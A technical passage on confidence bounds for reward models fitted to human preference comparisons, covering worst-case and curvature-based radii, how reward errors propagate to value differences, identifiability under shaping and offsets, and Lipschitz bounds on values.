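In the running example, let A, B and C have the features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, −1), so that the two weights are the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C. The data contain 100 comparisons of A with B and 100 of B with C, so Σ_D is half the identity matrix. If the analyst limits the weight vector to length 5, slightly above the fitted length of 4.7, gaps in the data can reach 5, because the compared options differ by vectors of length 1. Then 1/m is 150 and, at 95% confidence, ρ is 19.1, so the error in each gap can be up to 27.

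This bound is useless here, since the limit of 5 already keeps every error below 10. Reducing the bound from 27 to 1 would take about 146,000 comparisons. The standard errors are far smaller than the bound because the lemma combines two worst cases that never occur together. It assumes that the noise has its greatest variance, which happens at a gap of zero, and that the curvature has its smallest value, m, which happens at the largest gap. For a single pair at the limit D, the standard error is proportional to √(1/m), while the lemma's bound is proportional to 1/m. The bound is therefore too large by a factor of about 12 at D = 5 and 148 at D = 10.

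The ellipsoid also has the wrong shape, because Σ_D depends on which options people compared but not on how predictable their choices were. In this example, people compared both pairs equally often, so the ellipsoid is a circle, even though the data determine one gap 4.5 times more precisely than the other.

### Radii that use the local curvature

A remedy comes from work on logistic bandits, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks an option with features x and receives a success with probability σ(θ·x). If x is a feature difference and a success means choosing the first option, this is the same statistical model. Earlier analyses multiplied the confidence radius by the largest inverse slope, 1/m. Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, remove that factor by measuring distance with the total curvature

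H(θ) = Σ σ′(θ·x_i) x_i x_iᵀ + λI

The variance of the noise in comparison i is σ′(θ*·x_i), which is also the weight of that comparison in H(θ*). A lopsided comparison therefore counts as uninformative and as quiet at once, and the analysis never has to pair the largest noise with the smallest curvature. If the fit lies within the limit B and no feature difference is longer than 1, the true weights satisfy ‖θ* − θ̂‖_(H(θ*)) ≤ ρ with probability at least 1 − δ, where

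ρ = (1 + 2B) [ √λ(B + ½) + (2/√λ)(d ln 2 + ln(1/δ) + (d/2) ln(1 + n/(4dλ))) ]

The fit includes a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of the weight vector. The guarantee holds simultaneously after every comparison, even when earlier outcomes influence which pair comes next. Zhu and colleagues' lemma does not cover this, but it has smaller logarithmic terms.

Once the analyst has set B, every quantity in this ρ is known, so ρ can be computed. With B = 5 and λ = 3, which is close to the best choice for 200 comparisons, the running example gives ρ = 189. If the curvature is taken at the fitted gaps, the error can reach 40 for the first gap and 95 for the second, both worse than the 27 from the worst-case slope. The comparison is a little unfair because the curvature-based guarantee covers all sample sizes at once, but it shows that removing 1/m has a drawback. The curvature-based approach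 has the advantage when the range is wider. If B were 10, the worst-case radius would grow 146-fold, while the curvature-based one would rise only to about 520.

Removing 1/m from the radius also helps reward learning less than it helps bandits. Faury and colleagues want to predict the probability of success, which barely changes with a large error in the gap where the sigmoid is flat. A planner uses the gap itself. To convert the radius to an error in one gap, we divide by the square root of the curvature for that pair, which brings the slope back as a factor of √(1/σ′). The standard error of 1.005 for B and C contains the same factor. No choice of norm can remove this factor, because the comparisons contain little information about that gap.

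H(θ*), the curvature at the true weights, cannot be calculated because those weights are unknown. *Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025) proves a bound that also holds with the curvature at the fitted weights, which can be calculated. Another practical difficulty with the 2020 method was that a fit outside the allowed region had to be brought back by a non-convex minimisation. *Jointly Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2022) shows that the penalised fit can be used directly with a slightly larger radius.

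For fits without a penalty, *Near Optimal Pure Exploration in Logistic Bandits* (2024) proves a similar bound under the extra condition that the smallest eigenvalue of the curvature at the truth exceeds a threshold. The paper suggests that this threshold should grow with the logarithm of n. If the threshold were exactly ln n, it would be 5.3 for 200 comparisons, and the running example would not meet it because its smallest eigenvalue is 0.99. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) still uses the explicit 2020 inequality but sets λ by a formula instead of leaving it open, which raises the bracketed factor in ρ from 17 to 24 in the running example.

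### General classes of reward functions

The bounds so far depend on d, the number of weights in a linear reward. For other rewards, theorists replace d with a measure of how many distinguishable functions could be fitted. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the bracketing number. A bracket is a pair of functions, one slightly below the other, and the bracketing number 𝒩 is the fewest brackets needed to enclose the choice probabilities of every reward function in the class. For linear rewards, log 𝒩 is roughly proportional to d.

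*LEASE* (2024) states the resulting bound for a maximum likelihood fit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the errors in the fitted choice probabilities over the n recorded comparisons satisfy

Σ (p̂_i − p_i)² ≤ C ln(𝒩/δ)

The slope of the sigmoid doesn't appear, because this is a statement about probabilities. *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) has a bound of the same kind for a preference function that predicts choices directly, so it needs no conversion to rewards. Here a planner needs rewards, and an error in a gap is at most 1/m times the error in its probability. In a sum of squares the factor becomes 1/m²:

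Σ (Δ̂_i − Δ_i)² ≤ C ln(𝒩/δ)/m²

The factor 1/m² is about 22,600 at D = 5 and about 485 million at D = 10. The inverse slope 1/m is squared because the bound is on squared error. Dividing the bound by n and taking the square root gives a root-mean-square gap error of √(C ln(𝒩/δ)/n)/m, which matches the lemma for linear rewards with ln 𝒩 in place of d.

The bound assumes that the true reward belongs to the class and that gaps have a known limit. It controls the error averaged over the recorded pairs, so the error on any one pair may be large. C is an unspecified absolute constant, and calculating 𝒩 for a neural network is impractical. An analyst can use the formula to see how the error scales, but not to calculate a radius.

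*OPRIDE* (2026) has a better dependence on κ, a measure of the link function's nonlinearity: its bound on the part of a policy's shortfall that comes from preference errors grows with √κ. If κ stands for 1/m, as it does for Faury and colleagues, the factor at D = 5 is 12 instead of 150, in line with the standard error of a single pair. This bound too leaves its constants unspecified. It also depends on the logarithm of the reward class's size and on the class's eluder dimension, which measures how often new observations can differ from what a fit to the earlier ones predicts.

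Explicit constants are possible for a finite list of candidate rewards. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, assume that the list contains the truth and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Gaps then can't exceed 1, and the inverse slope is at most 5.1. If N is the number of candidates, the policy that is best for the fitted reward comes within ε of the optimum, including the penalty for drifting from the reference model, when

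n ≥ 6η e^(2η+1) · c · ln(N/δ)/ε

Here η is 1/β, the inverse of the penalty coefficient, and c measures how well the data cover the reference model's answers, with c = 1 for a perfect match. With 1,000 candidates, β = 1, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 12,000 comparisons. At β = 0.1, the upper end of the range Kim and colleagues describe as usual, it gives about 8 trillion. This constant can be computed, but its value is useful only when the penalty is strong.

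### Deep networks

A network that scores answers has far too many possible settings to list. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, assume instead that the true reward is smooth. The network must be able to approximate the reward, which favours a large network, and also estimate it from n comparisons, which favours a small one. With the best balance, the bound on the squared reward error shrinks as

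n^(−s/(d+2s))

apart from logarithms, where d is now the number of inputs and s is roughly the number of derivatives the reward has. With 10 inputs and s = 2, halving the bound takes 128 times as many comparisons. With 100 inputs it takes 2⁵², or about 4.5 quadrillion, times as many. Language-model embeddings usually have more than 100 dimensions, so this rate can't explain why reward models work with the amounts of data that developers collect. The true reward must have more structure than smoothness alone.

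The denominator of the squared-error bound contains the minimum curvature of the log-likelihood to the first power. For the Bradley-Terry model this curvature is the slope floor m, so the bound scales as 1/m, whereas the function-class bound scaled as 1/m². But the rate is slower, since even the purely statistical part of the squared error falls as 1/√n, compared with 1/n for linear rewards. The denominator also contains a coverage term, which goes to zero if the comparisons fail to link all the available actions.

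Luo and colleagues seem to make a mistake about the range similar to the one in Lemma 3.1. They take the minimum curvature over gaps no larger than the largest single reward. But their normalisation makes the rewards at each state sum to zero, so with two actions the rewards are r and −r and the gap is 2r. In their simulations the largest reward is 2, so gaps can reach 4, where the sigmoid's slope is about a sixth of its value at 2.

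The theorem does not give the value of a universal constant, and it prescribes a very large network. With 10 inputs, s = 2 and the 16,384 training comparisons used in the simulations, its formulas give a width of about a million and a depth of about 48,000 layers. The simulations used widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13. Policies improved as the networks grew, then got worse, and a broad range of sizes did almost equally well. This supports the trade-off between approximation and estimation, but not the particular sizes in the theorem.

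*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* proves a related result for networks that take embeddings as input. It first bounds the error in the choice probabilities, then divides by the sigmoid's slope, p(1 − p), at a probability p between the fitted and true ones. Because this slope is specific to each pair, pairs with close rewards get much tighter bounds than pairs with very different rewards. The result requires training to come close enough to the lowest possible loss, and the paper again leaves the constants unspecified.

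### A bound meant to be computed

Zhu and colleagues extend their lemma to bound the parameter error for nonlinear rewards, using the gradient of the reward with respect to its parameters in place of the features. Terms proportional to the reward's second derivative remain under the square root, so the bound never reaches zero, however many comparisons people make.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, remove those remaining terms. They also want a bound that an analyst can evaluate without knowing the true parameters. For linear rewards with λ = 0 it is

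ρ = (1/m) √( (d + 2√(dt) + 2t)/n ), with t = ln(2/δ)

This is the worst-case bound again, with explicit constants. In the running example, it allows an error of up to 58 in each gap. Chen and colleagues call it tighter than Zhu and colleagues' lemma because it lacks the λB² term. But their bound requires the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_D to be positive, and in that case the lemma also allows λ = 0, which removes the term there too. For linear rewards, the improvement is therefore mainly that the bound gives a value for C.

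The nonlinear case is a theoretical advance because the error goes to zero with enough data. A second version of the theorem replaces the covariance at the true parameters with the covariance at the fitted ones, so the analyst can calculate the smallest eigenvalue. The other inputs to the bound are harder to obtain. They are limits on the reward's first and second derivatives, and on how fast the second derivatives change, over all allowed parameters and trajectories. The bound also holds only above an unspecified number of comparisons, and only if the allowed region is small.

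The last condition comes from the proof, which ends in a quadratic inequality. The inequality holds if the error is below its smaller root or above its larger one, and only a limit on the parameters can rule out the large errors. This limit can be very strict. Suppose there are 84 parameters, as in the paper's robot-simulation experiment, the reward's gradient has length at most 1, and the limits on its second derivatives and their rate of change are all 0.01. Even with unlimited data, perfectly even coverage and the largest possible sigmoid slope of 1/4, the parameters must lie within about 0.002 of the centre of the allowed region, so an analyst who could guarantee this would already know the reward almost exactly.

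## From reward error to errors in value differences

In the running example, state s1 leads to A, and state s2 leads to B or C with equal chance. The difference between their values came to 3.29. This is the fitted gap between A and B plus half the fitted gap between B and C, so the errors in both gaps carry over to it.

### The interval in the running example

The two gaps come from separate sets of comparisons, so their errors are independent and the variances add. Halving a gap divides its variance by four. With standard errors of 0.225 and 1.005 for the two gaps, the standard error of the value difference is

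√(0.225² + 0.25 · 1.005²) = 0.55

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% interval of 2.2 to 4.4. The gap between B and C contributes 83% of the variance, even though it has half the weight.

The alternative that keeps everything within 1.92 of the maximum log-likelihood gives 2.4 to 4.8.

The planner would give up 3 units to reach s1 instead of s2, but not 3.5. Each amount lies well inside both intervals, so 200 comparisons are too few to settle whether either is worth giving up.

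### The bound for linear rewards

The same calculation works for any linear reward and any fixed policy. If the reward at each step is θ·φ, the weights come out of the expected sum:

V(s) = E[Σ γᵗ θ·φ_t] = θ·ψ(s), with ψ(s) = E[Σ γᵗ φ_t]

The vector ψ(s), called the successor features of s, is the expected discounted sum of features from s onward under the policy. It depends on the policy and the transitions, but not on people's preferences. We assume for now that the planner has the exact ψ(s).

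Let v = ψ(s) − ψ(s′). The fitted value difference is θ̂·v and the true one is θ*·v, so the error is (θ̂ − θ*)·v. The confidence radius ρ, derived in "The confidence radius of a fitted preference model", limits the length of θ̂ − θ* as measured by a matrix Σ. To use it, insert Σ^(1/2)Σ^(−1/2) between the two vectors and apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

|(θ̂ − θ*)·v| ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ · ‖v‖_(Σ⁻¹) ≤ ρ‖ψ(s) − ψ(s′)‖_(Σ⁻¹)

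The last factor is the length of v = ψ(s) − ψ(s′), measured in the inverse data covariance Σ⁻¹. It is small when people often compared options that differ in the same way as the two futures, and large when they rarely did. No smaller bound is possible if we know only that the true weights lie in the ellipsoid, because a weight error of ρΣ⁻¹v/‖v‖_(Σ⁻¹) puts them on its surface and attains the bound. Zhu and colleagues use the same step to find a policy's lowest expected reward over all weights in the ellipsoid.

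In the running example, ψ(s1) = (1, 0) and ψ(s2) = (0, −½), so v = (1, ½). The Fisher information has diagonal entries 19.71 and 0.99, so measuring v with its inverse gives √(1/19.71 + 0.25/0.99) = 0.55, which is again the standard error. The guaranteed radii give much larger bounds. With the worst-case slope, ρ was 19.1 and the corresponding length of v is 1.58, so the bound is 30. With the curvature-based radius of Faury and colleagues, it is 62. The analyst's assumption that the weight vector has length at most 5 already limits the error to about 11, so neither bound adds anything with this amount of data.

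A bound derived from the ellipsoid holds for all pairs of states and all policies at once. The interval of 2.2 to 4.4 is valid only for a value difference chosen before seeing the data, but a planner searches many plans and picks one with a high estimated value. With two weights and the normal approximation, covering every value difference at once requires replacing 1.96 with 2.45, which widens the interval to between 1.9 and 4.6.

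### Rewards that recur

Now suppose s1 yields A at every step forever, s2 yields B or C with equal probability at every step, and γ = 0.9. Each expected feature sum is then 10 times as large as before, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The value difference becomes 32.9, with a standard error of 5.5 and a 95% interval of 22 to 44.

The same error in the estimated gap recurs at every step, so the errors accumulate instead of averaging out. The standard error therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Independent errors of the same size at each step would increase it by a factor of only 1/√(1 − γ²), or 2.3 at γ = 0.9. Standard errors fall as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so keeping the same absolute precision when γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 would take 100 times as many comparisons.

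In this example the relative error stays the same, because the value difference grows as fast as its standard error. Amplification does more harm when two futures are about equally good but contain different options. If one state yields B at every step and another yields A 82.2% of the time and C otherwise, the two have equal value under the fitted rewards for any γ. The standard error of their difference, however, is 0.26 for a single step and 2.6 at γ = 0.9.

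The full factor does not apply to every pair of states. If both states lead to the same state after one step, all later terms cancel, and the difference in the first example is 3.29 again. If the two futures merge with probability one half after each step, the factor is 1/(1 − 0.45) = 1.8. The central bound includes this effect through ψ(s) − ψ(s′).

### Bounds that use only the size of the reward error

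Sometimes an analyst knows roughly how large the reward errors are but not their signs, for instance when the reward model is a neural network. Let u be the fitted reward minus the true reward for a given state and action. For a fixed policy, values are linear in rewards, so the error in V(s) is the expected discounted sum of u from s onward.

If u always lies between −ε and ε, this sum is at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ) in absolute value. A value difference involves two such errors, which could have opposite signs, so its error is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) proves the bound of ε/(1 − γ) both for a fixed policy and for optimal values, where the policy changes with the reward.

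A sharper version uses the spread w, defined as the largest value of u minus the smallest. The error in each value lies between the smallest u divided by 1 − γ and the largest u divided by 1 − γ, so the error in a value difference is at most

w/(1 − γ)

Since w is at most 2ε, this bound is never looser than the other. Adding a constant to all the fitted rewards does not change it, which suits comparison data because the zero point of the rewards is arbitrary. Choosing the constant that minimizes ε gives ε = w/2, so the two bounds are then equal.

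Suppose each gap in the running example is too large by one standard error. With B as the zero point, the errors are 0.225 for A, 0 for B and −1.005 for C, so ε = 1.005 and w = 1.23. For rewards that recur with γ = 0.9, the bound from ε is 20.1 and the bound from w is 12.3. The actual error in the value difference is 10 · (0.225 + 1.005/2) = 7.3. The bound from w is higher than this because it allows for a state that always leads to C, while s2 leads to C half the time.

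When a confidence ellipsoid is available, the central bound is at least as tight as the spread bound that the same ellipsoid implies. The vector (1 − γ)ψ(s) is a weighted average of feature vectors, so (1 − γ)(ψ(s) − ψ(s′)) is an average of differences between pairs of them. An average of vectors can't be longer than the longest one, and replacing the average with the longest difference gives the spread bound. In the one-step example with the worst-case slope, the longest difference is between A and C, so the spread bound is 38, compared with 30 for the central bound.

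### What a wrong reward costs the planner

Errors in value differences matter to a planner only if they lead to a worse plan. Let π* be the best policy for the true reward and π̂ the best policy for the fitted one, and write U(π) for the expected discounted sum of u under π from the starting state. The fitted value of any policy is its true value plus U(π), so

V_true(π*) − V_true(π̂) = [V_fit(π*) − V_fit(π̂)] + U(π̂) − U(π*)

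The bracket is zero or negative, because no policy beats π̂ under the fitted reward. The loss is therefore at most U(π̂) − U(π*), which is at most w/(1 − γ), and so at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Touati and Ollivier prove the bound in terms of ε and add a term for a planner that does not fully optimize the reward it is given.

The bound is attainable. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 at every step forever and the other earns −1, but the fitted reward is 0 for both, and the planner breaks the tie by choosing the worse action. Then ε = 1, and at γ = 0.9 the planner loses 20 in discounted reward, which equals 2ε/(1 − γ).

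The loss is usually smaller, for two reasons. First, as Touati and Ollivier show state by state, each reward error affects U(π̂) − U(π*) in proportion to the difference in how often the two policies visit that state and action, so an error in a place that both visit equally often cancels. For linear rewards, the loss is therefore at most ρ times the inverse-covariance length of the difference between the two policies' successor features. Second, a moderate error often leaves the choice of plan unchanged. If reaching s1 and s2 carries the same penalty, the planner picks s1, which is right for every value difference in the interval from 2.2 to 4.4. If the penalty for s1 is 3 units larger and the true value difference is 2.2, the planner still picks s1 and loses 0.8.

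The optimal policy can change abruptly even when the loss is small. Touati and Ollivier give the example of two actions, one with reward 1 and another whose reward rises from just below 1 to just above it. The optimal value hardly changes, but the optimal policy may now visit entirely different states.

A penalty for drifting from a reference model, as used when tuning language models, removes this jump. Wu and colleagues point out that, with rewards between 0 and 1 and penalty coefficient β, the best policy gives every answer between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its reference probability. The effect on the loss can be worked out from the formula for the best policy q. Since the penalised objective of any policy falls short of the optimum by β times its divergence from q, a planner that uses q̂, the best policy for the fitted reward, loses β times the divergence of q̂ from q. Now let f(t) be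 the logarithm of the average of e^(tu/β) under q. The divergence equals f′(1) − f(1), which is the integral of t·f″(t) from 0 to 1. Because f″(t) is the variance of a quantity with spread w/β, it is at most w²/(4β²), and so

loss ≤ w²/(8β)

Halving the reward error now quarters the bound, whereas it only halved the earlier one. This is why the number of comparisons Wu and colleagues need to come within ε of the optimum is proportional to 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for unpenalised problems in general. With the errors from the running example and β = 1, the bound is 0.19. The actual loss is much smaller, about 0.008, because the tuned model almost never chooses C, which has the largest error. The quadratic bound loses its advantage when β is small. At β = 0.1 it is 1.9, above the single-step spread bound of 1.23.

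For longer tasks, much depends on whether people judge single steps or complete trajectories. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study tasks of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each. Their algorithm sees one noisy score per trajectory, whose average is the trajectory's total reward, and its loss is of order

H²√(C/n)

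Here n is the number of trajectories, and C is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the best policy visits the pair to how often the data do. Doubling the length of the task multiplies the number of trajectories needed by 16. Observing the reward at every step would save a factor of H, which is lost when H rewards are compressed into one number. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this loss in general, even with deterministic transitions, only two actions and good coverage.

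Ren and Xie extend the guarantee to comparisons of two trajectories, with the same dependence on H "up to preference model constants". These constants could matter more than the H² factor. If the summed rewards go into the sigmoid without rescaling, those of two trajectories can differ by as much as H. The inverse slope 1/m then grows exponentially with H and is about 22,000 at H = 10. The trajectory bound of Zhu and colleagues also has H in the exponent.

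### Directions that the comparisons never measure

More comparisons shrink ρ, but they don't help estimate a value difference that depends on something the comparisons never vary. In that case, ψ(s) − ψ(s′) has a component in a direction with no data, so its norm under the inverse covariance is infinite, and so is the central bound. Adding λI to the covariance makes the bound finite, but only because the weights are assumed to be bounded.

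Zhu and colleagues give a small example with one state and two actions, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The feature difference in every comparison is (0, 1), so the data contain no information about the first weight. The data therefore can't determine the reward of either action on its own, but their feature difference has an inverse-covariance length of 1.

Here the undetermined part is harmless because it cancels out of the only available choice. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) turn this observation into a general test. For a given kind of data, they identify all the changes to a reward function that could not be detected even with unlimited data. For each possible use of the reward, they also identify the changes that leave the result the same. The data suffice for that use if every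 undetectable change leaves the result the same. The test can give different answers for computing an optimal policy and computing a value difference.

### The constant when episodes differ in length

A constant added to every reward cancels from a value difference only when both states have equally many steps ahead of them.

Suppose a maze has a true reward of −1 per step until the exit, with no discounting. State s is two steps from the exit and s′ is five steps away, so their values are −2 and −5, and s is better by 3. Adding 2 to every reward changes these values to 2 and 5, so s′ looks better by 3. A planner using the shifted reward would avoid the exit, since every extra step now earns 1.

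*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) explains why comparisons may not reveal the shift. Without discounting, adding a constant c to the reward at each step adds c times a segment's length to its total reward. If both segments have the same length, these amounts cancel and the choice probability stays the same. The paper reports that, with both synthetic and human preferences, learning from total reward then performs "catastrophically poorly" in tasks of variable length unless something else fixes the constant.

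Comparisons between segments of different lengths would determine the constant if people judge by total reward. Otherwise the constant comes from a convention, such as the mean reward of zero that Christiano and colleagues imposed. In the maze, setting the mean reward to zero would remove the penalty for taking longer.

### Comparisons within a single state

People often compare only actions available in the same state, or answers to the same prompt. In that case, adding a different offset b(s) to all the rewards in each state doesn't change any predicted choice. *ResponseRank* (2025) states the corresponding condition for language models, which is that fitted scores are comparable only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons.

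The offsets are harmless in a one-step choice. If every answer to a prompt gains 10 points, the best answer is still the best. The offset also cancels when there is a drift penalty, because it is the same for every answer to the prompt.

Planning over several steps, however, can depend on reward differences between conversations, which comparisons within each conversation don't determine. Suppose an assistant can either ask the user a question, which leads to conversation X, or guess what the user wants, which leads to conversation Y. In each conversation it then gives one of two answers, and people's choices between them imply that the better answer's reward is higher by 1. Rewards of 1 and 0 in both conversations fit these choices, but rewards of 1 and 0 in X and 11 and 10 in Y fit them equally well. The decision whether to ask depends entirely on the value of X minus the value of Y. If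 the assistant gives the better answer each time, this difference is 0 with the first set of rewards and −10 with the second.

A reward model will still produce some value for the offset. If each answer has its own separate reward, the analyst might follow Luo and colleagues and make the rewards in each state sum to zero, which here would make X and Y equally good by assumption. In a neural network that scores every conversation, the offset depends on the architecture, the initial weights and what the network generalises from other comparisons.

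Ordinary checks can miss this error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, instead of treating its raw score as an absolute utility. If each held-out pair also compares two answers to the same prompt, a model can be perfectly accurate and calibrated but still have arbitrary offsets. Only the resulting behaviour over several steps would reveal them.

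Comparing outcomes across conversations would determine the offsets, and Zhu and colleagues note that their analysis extends to comparisons between different states. People may also already judge each action by everything that follows from it. Zhu and colleagues model this case by replacing each action's immediate reward in the sigmoid with its optimal long-run value, Q*(s, a). The fit then yields differences in long-run value between actions in the same state, and the program can take the action with the highest fitted value without planning. Planning with these values as if they were immediate rewards would count later rewards more than once.

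### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a whole family of changes to the reward never affects which policies are optimal. Pick any function Φ of the state, called a potential, with Φ = 0 where the task ends. Then replace the reward for moving from s to s′ by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory, the γΦ(s′) that the program gains on entering a state cancels the Φ(s′) that it pays on leaving, once discounting is applied. Only the first term survives, so every trajectory that starts in s changes its total by −Φ(s). It follows that

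V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

under every policy. All the actions available in s shift by the same amount and keep their order. The value difference between s and s′, however, changes by Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which can be any number at all.

In a small example, the program starts in s0 and moves to s1 or s2, and one more step ends the task. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is 5 in s1 and 0 elsewhere.

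| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Move from s0 to s1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Move from s1 to the end | 3 | −2 |
| Move from s0 to s2 | 0 | 0 |
| Move from s2 to the end | 1 | 1 |
| Discounted total through s1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Discounted total through s2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| V(s1) − V(s2) | 2 | −3 |

People who compare the two complete routes see a gap of 1.8 under either reward, so we can't tell from their choices which reward is right. A planner that starts in s0 also goes to s1 under either reward. But someone who uses the fitted values to decide whether to place the program in s1 or s2 will get the wrong answer under the shaped reward, because the difference between the two values is off by 5 units.

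Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories from the task's starting states determine the reward except for the rewards of transitions that the program can never reach and shaping by a potential that has the same value in every starting state. The requirement that the potential be the same in every starting state assumes that people also compare trajectories with different starts. If both trajectories in each pair begin in the same state, as in the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, the potential can also differ between starting states, so the data do not determine even the value differences between those states.

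When the task never ends, adding a constant c to every reward is a form of shaping, with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. In a task that ends, the potential must be zero at the end, so adding a constant is no longer shaping and can change the optimal policy, as it did in the maze.

Comparing parts of trajectories removes most of this freedom. In the table, a comparison of only the first moves would have a gap of 0 under the original reward and 4.5 under the shaped one. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between all possible fragments determine the reward of every possible transition. These fragments include single transitions and the empty fragment, whose total of zero fixes the constant. Actual data contain a narrower range of fragments. Christiano and colleagues used short clips of equal length, which start at many different points and so should expose most shaping, but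 do not determine the constant. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of restricting fragment length to future work.

If people judge actions by long-run value, the reward is even less certain. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal chance. Rewards of 1 and 1 for the two transitions have the same average as rewards of 11 and −9, so both pairs give the same long-run values. Skalse and colleagues show that this ambiguity becomes a problem when the reward is used in an environment with different transition probabilities. If the action now leads to the second state 90% of the time, the average reward is 1 for the first pair and −7 for the second.

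All these results assume unlimited data from people whose choices follow the sigmoid exactly, with a known scale. The noise in those choices makes it possible to recover the sizes of the reward gaps. If everyone always picked the option with the higher reward, the comparisons in the running example would show only that A ranks above B and B above C. That order alone doesn't determine whether getting B for certain is better than an even chance of A or C. B is better by 1.8 under the fitted rewards, but the gamble is better by 4.5 if the rewards for A, B and C are 10, 0 and −1, which have the same order.

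## How strongly values respond to changes in the state

A fitted value difference mixes two quantities. Let V_true and V_fit be the values of a fixed policy under the true and fitted rewards, and let U(s) be the expected discounted sum of reward errors from state s onward. Then

V_fit(s) − V_fit(s′) = [V_true(s) − V_true(s′)] + [U(s) − U(s′)]

The change in V_true is how much the state matters, and it would remain even if we knew people's preferences perfectly. The change in U is estimation error, which more comparisons can reduce. If states have a distance between them, as positions or temperatures do, Lipschitz constants for V_true and U bound how much each can change over a given distance.

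### The standard bound

We assume that the reward of each action changes by at most L_r per unit of the distance d(s, s′) between states. A similar bound for transitions requires a distance between probability distributions, usually the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The transitions have Lipschitz constant L_P if taking the same action in any two states s and s′ leads to next-state distributions at most L_P·d(s, s′) apart. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, its averages under two distributions differ by at most L times their Wasserstein distance.

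Value iteration computes optimal values by starting from V₀ = 0 and repeating

V_(n+1)(s) = max_a [r(s, a) + γ E V_n(next state)]

If V_n has Lipschitz constant L_n, the bracket changes by at most L_r + γL_P L_n per unit of distance, whatever the action. The largest of several such quantities can't change faster than that either. Starting from zero, the constants therefore stay below L_r(1 + γL_P + (γL_P)² + …). If γL_P is below 1, this sum converges and

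|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ L_r d(s, s′)/(1 − γL_P)

Asadi, Misra and Littman prove the bound for the values of state-action pairs in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018). *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) gives the same argument for costs.

The bound is exact when the state is a number x, the reward is x, and each step multiplies x by a. The value is then x/(1 − γa). At γ = 0.9, it changes by about 1.8 per unit of x when a = 0.5, by 10 when a = 1, and by about 18 when a = 1.05. Above about a = 1.11, the discounted sum of rewards diverges.

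Ordinary problems can violate the condition on γL_P. Asadi and colleagues describe a grid in which an obstacle can block one of two neighbouring moves, leaving the two positions twice as far apart. Their constant for this grid is 2, so the bound would hold only for γ below 0.5.

If no two states are further apart than some distance D, a weaker result still holds. *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (2024) bounds the distance after t steps by the smaller of L_P^t·d(s, s′) and D. With L_P = 2, γ = 0.9 and L_r = D = 1, the resulting bound on the value difference is 3.9 for states a thousandth apart and 1.4 for states a millionth apart. The value is continuous, but the bound shrinks very slowly as the states approach each other.

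A fixed policy needs one more assumption, because it may act differently in two neighbouring states. If it goes left below x = 0 and right above it, its value can jump at zero. The optimal policy can also switch there, but only where the two actions are equally good. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) handles this by giving the policy its own Lipschitz constant L_π. The bound becomes

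(L_r + L_π L_r^a)/(1 − γ(L_P + L_π L_P^a))

where L_r^a and L_P^a are the constants of reward and transitions with respect to the action. With L_r = 1, L_r^a = 0, L_P = 0.5 and L_P^a = 1, a policy with L_π = 0.5 raises the constant from 1.8 to 10. *DeepMDP* (2019) lists only a small set of policies whose values are known to be Lipschitz, including the optimal policy and policies that ignore the state.

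### Adding the confidence radius

With a linear reward, the error in state s is u(s) = (θ̂ − θ*)·φ(s). The step that led to the bound in expected features, in "From reward error to errors in value differences", also applies to a single reward:

|u(s) − u(s′)| ≤ ρ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖_(Σ⁻¹) ≤ ρL_φ d(s, s′)/√λ_min

Here L_φ is the Lipschitz constant of the features and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the regularised covariance Σ. The reward error therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most ρL_φ/√λ_min. For a fixed policy, U is simply the value function of the reward u, so the standard bound applies to it too. The error in the value difference is at most

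ρL_φ d(s, s′)/(√λ_min (1 − γL_P))

with L_φ and L_P measured under that policy. Unlike the spread bound w/(1 − γ), this one goes to zero as the two states approach each other. It also doesn't require the successor features ψ. However, it is never tighter than the bound that uses them, because λ_min describes the direction in which the data are weakest, even if the two states differ in another direction.

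Suppose that at each step a state x between 0 and 1 yields B with probability x and C otherwise, and then x halves. With γ = 0.9, the fitted value changes by 4.595/0.55 = 8.4 per unit of x. To bound the error, we use the Fisher information as Σ and a radius of 2.45, which covers all directions at once. The smallest eigenvalue of Σ is 0.99, so the error is at most 4.5 per unit of x, about half the fitted change.

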